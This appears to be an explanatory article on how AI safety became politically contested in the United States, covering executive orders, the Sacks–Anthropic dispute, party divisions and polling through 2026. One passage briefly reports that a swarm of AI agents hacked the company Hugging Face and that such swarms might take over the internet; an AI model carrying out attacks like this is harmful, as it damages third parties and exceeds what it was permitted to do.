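# The politicisation of AI safety and the growing role of governments in frontier AI development

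## What do politicisation and government involvement mean here?

AI safety is the research and the rules meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour nobody intended. Much of the concern centres on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The idea is decades old, but it drew little attention from politicians before 2023. Since then it has become a subject of open political conflict, above all in the United States. Governments have also begun to buy frontier models, test them, restrict them and promote the industry that makes them.

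Some of the conflict over AI safety arises because the term is so broad. The German Marshall Fund, in *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, counts privacy breaches and biased hiring software as AI safety problems, alongside AI-engineered pathogens that could threaten humanity. The fund finds that the phrase has grown contentious since 2025, as have AI safety topics that involve race and gender. Bans on sexual deepfakes (fabricated intimate images of real people) and openness about AI incidents still have broad support in both US parties. A politician can therefore denounce "AI safety" and still vote for a safety measure, and a poll about the phrase may give a different result from a poll about a particular rule.

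### Salience, politicisation, polarisation and control

Commentators use the word "politicised" loosely for several conditions that can occur separately. One is salience, the weight that voters give an issue when they decide how to vote. If nearly everyone favours a rule but hardly anyone bases their vote on it, politicians can ignore the rule without losing many votes.

Politicisation in the strict sense is a process of open conflict. de Wilde (2011), writing about the European Union, defined it as a growing divergence of opinions, interests or values, and the extent to which people publicly press them on policymakers. An issue is therefore not politicised if officials disagree about it only in private, or if the public all demands the same thing. Later scholars of EU politics usually look for three signs: rising salience, diverging opinions, and more people taking part or paying attention.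 They also found that parliaments and newspapers took up European disputes more readily than ordinary citizens did. Zürn notes in *Politicization compared* that research on national politics, the EU and international institutions shares this definition of politicisation, even though the three groups of scholars rarely draw on one another's work.

Partisan polarisation is narrower than politicisation, because people can divide along lines other than party. If 65% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans want mandatory tests for frontier models, and a year later the figures are 70% and 50%, the partisan gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 20 and the parties' supporters have polarised. If support instead rises to 80% in both parties while companies and campaigners fight over the details on television, the question is politicised but there is no partisan gap. A fight between two wings of one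 party is also politicisation, but a poll that compares only Democrats with Republicans won't show it.

Politicisation has another meaning in disputes about scientific findings. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, define it as emphasising the uncertainty in every scientific result to cast doubt on whether scientists agree. Unlike misinformation, this tactic does not require stating anything false. It also differs from ordinary framing, in which rivals draw attention to different consequences of a policy, such as jobs and pollution. Interest groups and private citizens can use it, as well as politicians.

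Bolsen and Druckman ran survey experiments about hydraulic fracturing and carbon nanotubes on nationally representative US samples. Attempts to cast doubt on a scientific consensus had less effect when people were warned in advance to dismiss them. Corrections made afterwards also helped, but less. Bolsen and Druckman attribute the smaller effect to people's habit of judging new evidence by the opinion they already hold.

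This definition only partly fits AI safety. It applies where there are sound findings to cast doubt on, and AI safety has some, such as records of what a particular model did in a particular test. But researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and a senator who points this out is not politicising science in Bolsen and Druckman's sense. The effect on the public may also differ. Bolsen and Druckman's theory concerns reassuring findings about a new technology, where doubt makes people more anxious and less supportive. Doubt about an alarming test result could plausibly make people less anxious.

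Political control of an expert agency is a question of staffing and structure, and it can happen without any public quarrel. The US government employs career civil servants, whom it hires and promotes on merit and cannot easily dismiss, and political appointees, whom the president or an agency head can choose and remove almost at will. Lewis (2005), in *Staffing Alone*, separates four practices that scholars have called politicisation:

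- placing appointees above career staff, or in posts that professionals used to hold;
- choosing appointees for loyalty alone;
- drawing civil servants into political fights;
- promoting staff for their political attitudes.

He also describes how presidents do it. They can reclassify a career post as a political one, put a new layer of appointees over an existing office, reorganise, build a parallel office, or order layoffs, which tend to drive out more career staff than they remove directly.

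The classic case for politicisation comes from the political scientist Terry Moe (1985). By Lewis's account, Moe argued that the public holds presidents responsible for the whole government's performance, so presidents of either party have reason to want officials who respond to them. Wolf, in *Neutral and Responsive Competence*, sums up Moe's contrast as one between the "neutral competence" of established institutions and the "responsive competence" that modern presidents seek. Responsive officials serve a president's own interests, but there is also a democratic reason to want them, because voters have little control over experts who can disregard an elected president. The second Trump administration takes the argument much further. Lewis (2026), in *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System*, traces its staffing policy to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution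 gives the president all executive power and that laws protecting officials from dismissal are therefore largely invalid.

Lewis's own research is less favourable to political control. In *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (2009), he argued that presidents also use appointments to reward supporters, and that too many appointees can make an agency harder to control. His example was the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had two to three times as many appointees as other agencies of its size. Evaluators found it less competent and less responsive as a result. Lewis (2024) later reviewed the evidence and reported that programmes run by appointees score worse on several measures than comparable programmes run by career managers, but also concluded that an agency needs some appointees to perform well. Most of this evidence is correlational, and government performance is hard to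 measure, so the findings are a better basis for general caution than for judging any single agency.

According to this research, presidents tend to add appointees to agencies whose outlook differs from their own and whose work is high on their agenda. They hold back where the work is technical and a failure would be damaging and visible. A body that tests frontier models may well meet all of these conditions, so it is not obvious what the research predicts for it.

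### Five roles for a government

"Government involvement" is also a broad term. A government can have at least five kinds of relationship with a frontier developer, and each gives the government a different form of power.

| Role | What the government gains | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Customer: buys the use of models | Capable tools, and a large buyer's influence over terms | Reliance on the contract; pressure to loosen or change its usage rules |
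| Tester: examines models, often before release | Early knowledge of dangerous capabilities | Staff time; access for outsiders to unreleased products |
| Gatekeeper: decides whether a model may be released, sold or exported | Power to delay or forbid | Lost time and sales; the risk of a refusal |
| Promoter or funder: offers money, land, energy or diplomatic help | A stronger domestic industry, and some say in where it builds | Conditions on the help; exposure when the government changes |
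| Owner: holds shares or runs the laboratory | Direct control and a share of any profit | Loss of independence and of part of the profit |

A government is a gatekeeper, rather than only a tester, when it can refuse to let a model be released. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, formally limits the government to testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's cybersecurity provisions as an attempt to widen voluntary national-security oversight of advanced models without formal licensing. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order expressly prohibits any licensing or preclearance requirement, and an earlier outline had suggested a longer period of 90 days for the government to assess new models. In practice, the boundary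 may be less firm than the text suggests, because a developer that fears losing a contract or an export licence may treat a request for early access as a condition of release.

One government usually holds several of these roles, and they can conflict. Officials who promote a national industry want its products sold widely and soon, while officials who test the products may find reasons to delay them. A military customer may want a model with fewer restrictions than the testers recommend.

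### The starting point in 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration began by asking AI companies for voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 it announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies agreed to test the security of their models before release, share information about managing risks and invest in cybersecurity. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight of commercial systems. Eight more companies joined in September. Officials called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

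The weakness of the commitments was enforcement, since they were voluntary and created no new legal duty. The federal AI Risk Management Framework, released six months earlier, was also voluntary, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice by a privacy advocacy group. But the agreement needed no vote in Congress, and it publicly committed rival companies to the same practices within months of AI becoming a mainstream political topic.

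On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which imposed firmer duties. Most of its text assigned work to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 applied to companies. A developer that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. In the White House's *House Document 118-75*, Biden told Congress that he was also imposing record-keeping and reporting duties concerning foreign customers who rent American computing power, including those who use it to train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

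None of this let the government block a release. In terms of the five roles, the order made the government a better-informed tester. It was still controversial, partly because of its legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that Biden took his authority for section 4.2 from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers to secure the nation's defence. Critics could reasonably doubt that Congress meant that law to cover reports on commercial software, but the administration was using an existing statute to get information about models with possible military and criminal uses. No court settled the matter before Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

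In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the resulting declaration, in which the signatories recognised that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and called for international cooperation. Around the summit Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced models. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Both institutes have since changed their names, and the American one has also changed its mission.

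By the end of 2024, the federal approach to frontier models rested on company promises, an executive order and a young testing body. Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI safety, so a new president could change nearly all of this approach without congressional approval.

### How American law gets made, and unmade

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It takes effect without a vote in Congress, but its authority must come from the Constitution or an existing statute. Courts can strike it down, and a later president can revoke it without Congress.

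Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, and a federal agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power. A president acting alone has a much weaker legal basis for doing so. In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, the White House (2025) told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. According to the German Marshall Fund, many legal experts expected court challenges to the order because the Constitution leaves preemption to Congress.

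Passing a statute is slow. A bill needs a majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, but the Senate normally needs the votes of 60 of its 100 members to end debate and move to a final vote. A party with 53 seats therefore needs at least seven votes from senators outside the party. The 60-vote threshold doesn't apply to nominations or certain budget bills, which is why party leaders sometimes try to attach unrelated policies to those bills.

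The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override the veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can sustain the veto. Governors can also veto state bills, so a single elected official can stop an AI bill that the California or New York legislature has passed.

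## How did AI safety become a dispute between and within the American parties?

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised. The party had complained that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump also told his agencies to plan for lasting American dominance of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. After the repeal, developers could still test their models as they liked but no longer had a legal duty to report the results to the government.

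On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance addressed an international AI summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that large companies asking for safety rules might really want protection from competitors, and he promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias. The United States then declined to sign the summit's nonbinding declaration. American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), but their statement at the UN Security Council later that year went further.

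In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which aimed to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny. Fortune (2025) described the launch as a victory lap for "accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Their leader in Washington was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. That month Trump also signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing.

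### Sacks and Anthropic

Much of the early conflict centred on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and presents safety as its reason for existing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed the repeal of Biden's order, and in spring 2025 the company lobbied against a proposed freeze on state AI laws. Sacks counted Anthropic among the "doomers", a dismissive word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

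On 14 October 2025 Sacks replied on social media to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, so Sacks was claiming that Anthropic exaggerated AI's dangers to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors.

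A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He was conciliatory, saying that he strongly agreed with Vance's recent comments on AI and that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he also promised that Anthropic's models were not politically biased and that the company supported start-ups. Anthropic, which wanted to discuss dangerous capabilities, thus also had to answer complaints about bias and competition.

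### Why the dispute took on a party colour

Anthropic's personal ties to Democrats gave Republicans a reason to see the company as an opponent. Before the 2024 election, Amodei urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris and called Trump a "feudal warlord". Anthropic later hired several Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US testing centre, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI. Trump officials objected to these hires. Sacks reportedly saw the hires, and Amodei's choice to attend the World Economic Forum instead of the inauguration, as evidence that Anthropic would not support Trump's agenda.

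He also pointed to the company's association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded much of the early research on AI safety. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major donor to Democratic campaigns.

The hires also have a less partisan explanation. The federal government only began testing frontier models under Biden, so most people with experience of that work had served in his administration. Political ties don't explain the whole conflict either. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, senior OpenAI executive Greg Brockman and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and organisations affiliated with him, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump. In September 2026, Trump still rejected Altman's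 call for a slowdown, along with Amodei's.

Politicians also bundled AI safety with older disputes about bias and speech. Biden's order had covered discrimination and civil rights as well as dangerous capabilities, and Trump revoked all of it at once. The "woke AI" label let critics of a company's supposed political bias dismiss its warnings about cyberattacks too. By September 2026 Trump was also suggesting that people who wanted guardrails on AI had warned about climate change, which he likewise calls a hoax, according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). A supporter with no opinion on AI could easily infer from such remarks which side to take.

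The place of technology investors in Trump's coalition helps explain why safety advocates became a target. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argued before the events of 2026 that this "tech right" gives the president expertise, business ties and economic credibility, but few votes. The Christian right and jobs populists can deliver voters in states Republicans need. Technology investors therefore do best on issues that most voters ignore, and must avoid fights with stronger groups in the party.

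In Leicht's account, Sacks attacked safety advocates because doing so carried little political risk. No Republican senator was identified with their movement, whereas dismissing worries about jobs or children's mental health would have angered powerful Republicans. Leicht also blamed feuds within Silicon Valley and the safety movement's own mistakes. His account is an interpretation, and he was arguing for a truce between the two camps, but it explains why Sacks's chosen main opponents were people otherwise fairly friendly to technology.

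Leicht expected the investors to lose influence as voters began to care about AI. That had only partly happened by autumn 2026. More Republicans were opposing them, but Sacks could still change Trump's mind. Hindustan Times reported that in May 2026 he persuaded Trump in a last-minute call to scrap an order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. Sacks had already left his post as AI adviser in March to co-chair a White House technology council.

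### How good is the regulatory capture argument?

Safety rules usually have fixed costs, such as audits, reports and legal staff, which burden small companies more than large ones. Some rules would be especially hard on developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. If a law required developers to control how people use their models, a company that sells access over the internet could comply by monitoring its customers, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such control over people who run their own copies.

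OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial reasons to worry about open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines and adapt for less than the cost of a subscription. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. Many open-weight models come from China. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, told the magazine that the leading American developers lacked strong protection against cheaper rivals, even as they sought money from public investors. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the developers' appeals for a slowdown "very suspicious".

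In posts on 13 September 2026, Sacks also told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that they did not need permission to slow down. In his view, a developer that slows down alone bears the full burden of its caution, whereas a government-backed slowdown would make its competitors share it.

The argument is strongest against rules that the industry would write for itself. In August and September 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google was pitching an industry-funded body to set standards, modelled on the one that oversees American brokerage firms. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk worried about who would sit on it and feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Hindustan Times. They took these concerns to Trump, who did not agree to set up the body. Von Thun,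 who has no obvious reason to help Zuckerberg, Huang or Musk, also warned against letting developers form a "safety cartel".

But some of these rules don't fit the charge well. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that includes Anthropic but not most start-ups. A Republican bill in Utah used the same revenue threshold for its heaviest duties, and covered only developers above the computing threshold in Biden's order. The White House nonetheless wrote in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to that bill and considered it "unfixable", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so protecting small companies can't have been its only concern. The thresholds don't fully answer the charge, because a law with a high threshold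 can still burden large competitors, and a company may support a mild law to avoid a stricter one.

If worried developers slow themselves down, as Sacks suggested, rivals that don't may build the dangerous system instead. Amodei made this point in September 2026 when he said that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough. Competitors who agreed to slow down together might also face antitrust claims, which is one reason to involve the government.

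Several prominent people who warn about AI do not sell frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, has called for stronger safeguards for years. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Their warnings may be mistaken, but they are unlikely to come from a wish to shut out competitors. Even the critics who suspect commercial motives think the fear is sincere. Von Thun told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety were "very genuinely held", and Loke saw a mixture of safety concerns and commercial anxiety.

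Opponents of regulation also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips that would become less valuable in an AI slowdown. Sacks's investment firm has stakes in many AI start-ups and in Musk's SpaceX, although government ethics officials required it to sell some of its AI holdings. Some administration officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation, but Hindustan Times does not report that they found anything improper. Financial interests are a reason to examine who writes a rule, who has to obey it and whether it needlessly shuts out open-weight models, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the danger from AI is real.

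### Trump's answer to the call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and do damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He asked developers to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and democratic governments to coordinate standards and negotiate with China. Altman and Hassabis supported him, while Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times.

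Trump first responded the next day, during a visit to Ireland, saying that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, pointed out that the people asking for restraint included the heads of America's leading AI companies. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed.

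One of Trump's posts was hard to reconcile with his allies' capture argument. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule that would bankrupt Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly entrench them, so his objection and his allies' suspicions cannot both be right about the same rule.

The administration's more careful defenders argued that a slowdown in America would help China, and that investment in AI had accounted for a large share of recent economic growth. Sacks said existing laws on fraud and product liability were largely sufficient for now. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against writing rules for something Congress did not yet understand. Vance accepted that AI had risks, but said it felt "a little bit weird" for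 AI companies to beg for regulation and compared their request to a Trojan horse, in remarks quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

Existing law leaves some gaps. Liability suits come after the damage, and a company may be unable to pay for harm on the scale Amodei described. Trump claimed he already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, but CBS News found it unclear which rules he meant. In June, he had used export controls to block two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because he had no law specific to AI safety to use.

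By the end of the month Trump was friendlier to the companies. He had dinner with Amodei on 27 September and hosted technology executives at the White House two days later, when six companies signed a voluntary accord. Trump said there was "a lot of commonality in the room", but *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* (Huo, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Meta still opposed the coordinated slowdown that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. Trump still preferred self-regulation. He also said he would drop the word "artificial", which he thought sounded fake, and call the technology "super intelligence".

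In the Semafor column *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, published on 25 September, Gold (2026) called the administration and its allies "lonely" in insisting that AI development accelerate without ground rules from governments. She contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The two governments do differ on rules, since Beijing had updated its AI safety framework on 14 September, but the Chinese government also rejected a slowdown.

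Basu, writing for Axios, saw the dispute more as a stalemate between the two parties than as a sign that Trump was isolated. He thought agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year, and probably until early 2029. Trump still had the support of Johnson, Huang and Zuckerberg, but he was losing some of his own party.

### Republicans who disagree with the White House

Some of the disagreement was inside the administration. Anthropic's Mythos model, released gradually in the spring of 2026, alarmed officials who realised that people could use it for cyberattacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about the banks. He, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross often pushed for more scrutiny, while Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang urged Trump to keep regulation light. After Trump dropped the planned order in May, Wiles and Bessent persuaded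 him to sign a slimmer version in June.

Officials also contradicted one another in public. In May, colleagues of the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had to walk back his suggestion of safety reviews like those used to approve medicines, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Some officials complained to company executives that chief executives made it hard to build a consensus by disagreeing with each other and phoning Trump directly.

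In Congress, the best-known Republican dissenter is Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who approaches AI as a populist critic of large technology companies. In September 2026 he opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Raw Story, relaying a report by Politico, said that Hawley's campaign was exposing a split in the party (*MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession*, 2026).

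Other Republicans took similar positions. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the effort in July 2025 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, and the Senate backed her amendment 99 to 1. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development". The MS NOW count is better evidence of discomfort with Trump's language than of votes for a bill, because lawmakers can take a risk seriously without supporting any particular law.

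Doug Fiefia, a former Google sales manager, wrote the Utah bill and also opposes a federal freeze on state AI laws. His bill passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House letter. In June 2026 he defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Opposing the White House on AI didn't prevent him from winning, though the result doesn't show that AI decided the race.

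These Republicans have little in common beyond their objections to the White House's position. Bessent wants to protect the financial system, Hawley distrusts large technology companies and Fiefia defends the right of states to make their own laws. Republic World's *Tech Leaders Urge AI Oversight As Washington Divides On Regulation* reported that Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, expressed views at a Washington conference that overlapped with those of Senator Bernie Sanders. Such a group can embarrass the president or stop a freeze on state laws more easily than it can agree on a national system of regulation.

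### Democrats between a pause and conventional regulation

Most Democrats who spoke about AI in September 2026 wanted the government to act quickly. Former President Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority, and House Democrats met to discuss what to do, but the party had no shared plan. Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators.

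Other Democrats preferred measures that would let the companies continue their work. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a bipartisan committee with the power to compel testimony, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded federal safety reviews of OpenAI's models. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota worked with the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, on a plan that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Basu found that none of these proposals closely matched the companies' own requests, so supporting regulation does not necessarily mean supporting Anthropic.

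The Democratic Party also has members with close ties to the technology industry, especially in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier safety bill that his own party had passed. Several of the state's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill, as had technology companies. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which placed milder duties on frontier developers, so his record is hard to classify as pro-industry or pro-safety.

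Politicians in both parties were also growing tired of the people warning about AI. In October 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that sources close to the White House and Congress saw AI leaders as a political liability.

After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, disagreements within the party began to matter more for legislation. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same month, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which planned to help write bills and respond to AI incidents.

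Bipartisan cooperation on the FRONTIER Act looked less secure. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had written the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and was now revising it. Her version would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Lau and colleagues noted that Trahan might go ahead without him. She would still need Republican votes, because the Democrats' 56 seats in the new Senate are too few to end debate or override a veto.

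## Are voters divided by party over AI safety?

American voters are not divided by party on most safety rules. In the main national polls of 2025 and the first half of 2026, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to test or restrain the most advanced AI systems, though Democrats were often somewhat keener. The two groups differed more over whether they trusted the government to do this, and over data centres, the computing facilities that train and run AI models.

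In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit focused on American competitiveness in technology, asked adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. Most respondents (79%) also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

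The Gallup question did not name a particular rule, and it combined AI safety with data security. Someone worried only about stolen bank details could give the same answer as someone worried about engineered pathogens.

The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that polls on AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about more specific policies in an online survey on 10 and 11 June 2026. In one question, respondents first read that some officials feared red tape and slower innovation, while others wanted a review like the one for new drugs. They then chose between "light-touch oversight", in which companies would mostly test their own models and the government would step in after problems, and a formal government review before the most advanced models could be widely released. In the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose the review.

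The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI*, reprinted from USA Today, presented this result as bipartisan support for regulation. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), an article by the consultancy Penta Group, listed a 12-point partisan gap on safety review. Both descriptions are accurate, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The margin of error was 4.2 points for the whole sample, which included only about 350 Democrats and 340 Republicans. For the difference between the two groups, the margin is roughly 9 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 21 points.

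In a survey from August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed respondents on AI, including the fear that criminals or enemies could use it to take down energy grids, and showed them arguments on both sides before they answered. Afterwards, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured a government test before AI systems go into use. Support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons was also about equal, at 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, even after respondents read that abstaining from such weapons could give enemies the upper hand.

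| Policy | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules even if development slows | Vigers and Lall, 2025 | 88% | 79% |
| Government test before use | University of Maryland, 2025 | 81% | 84% |
| Formal review before release, rather than light-touch oversight | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 76% | 64% |
| Mandatory safety tests, in a bill before Congress | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 72% | 72% |
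| Required safeguards, rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 82% | 77% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems, rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 73% | 56% |

In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, majorities in both parties wanted required safeguards, but the parties differed by 17 points on a temporary ban. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the group's report on the poll, was right about the majorities, but it called partisan differences "negligible" and put the widest at 11 points, which the full results contradict.

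### When a gap is a split

Climate change is a useful comparison because Democrats and Republicans clearly disagree about it. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of Democrats but only 23% of Republicans called it a major threat to the country, a gap of 55 points.

Among Republican voters, 64% support safety review of AI before release, while 24% prefer light-touch oversight. About a quarter see climate change as a major threat. A Republican legislator who votes for AI safety review therefore has much less to fear from a primary challenger than one who calls climate change a major threat.

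Majorities of both parties agree on safety review, and a single poll can't show them moving apart, so the result is not evidence of polarisation. An earlier poll gives some reason to watch for it, however. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that in early 2025, 74% of both parties' supporters favoured safety requirements that included government approval before release. But that poll offered "no regulation" as the alternative, which is less attractive than light-touch oversight, so the party gap in the later poll could come from the difference in wording.

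The size of the gap between the parties doesn't show whether their majorities disagree. Majorities of both parties favoured a temporary ban, despite a 17-point gap. The gap was 18 points when Pew asked 3,605 adults in March 2025 whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, but this time the majorities were on opposite sides. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to do this, compared with 36% of Democrats. Most Democrats (56%) distrusted the United States to regulate AI, while 54% trusted the European Union to do so.

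### Trust changed with the president

Democrats are now less confident than Republicans that the US government will regulate AI effectively, a reversal since 2024, when Biden was president. Pew asked about this in 2024 and again in February 2026, when it surveyed 5,119 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% between the two surveys, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%.

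Democrats and Republicans also polarised over AI companies during the same period, in the sense that the gap between their views widened. In 2024, about six in ten in each party lacked confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly. By 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked that confidence, still a majority of each party.

One explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which measured American opinion daily, found a related pattern. From December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, Republicans on average supported AI development more than Democrats did. The project treats the effect of holding power as a hypothesis for further study. Democrats may also be reacting to the government's actions, since Trump revoked Biden's AI order and tried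 to stop states from writing their own rules. A Democrat who doubts that this administration will regulate AI well may still want strict regulation.

Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in general in 2023, but by June 2025 the parties were almost level. In a Pew survey of 5,023 adults that month, Anderson and Bishop found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The Democratic figure had risen from 31% in 2021, while the Republican figure had fallen by 9 points since 2023. If both trends continue, Democrats will become the more concerned party.

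### Data centres and jobs

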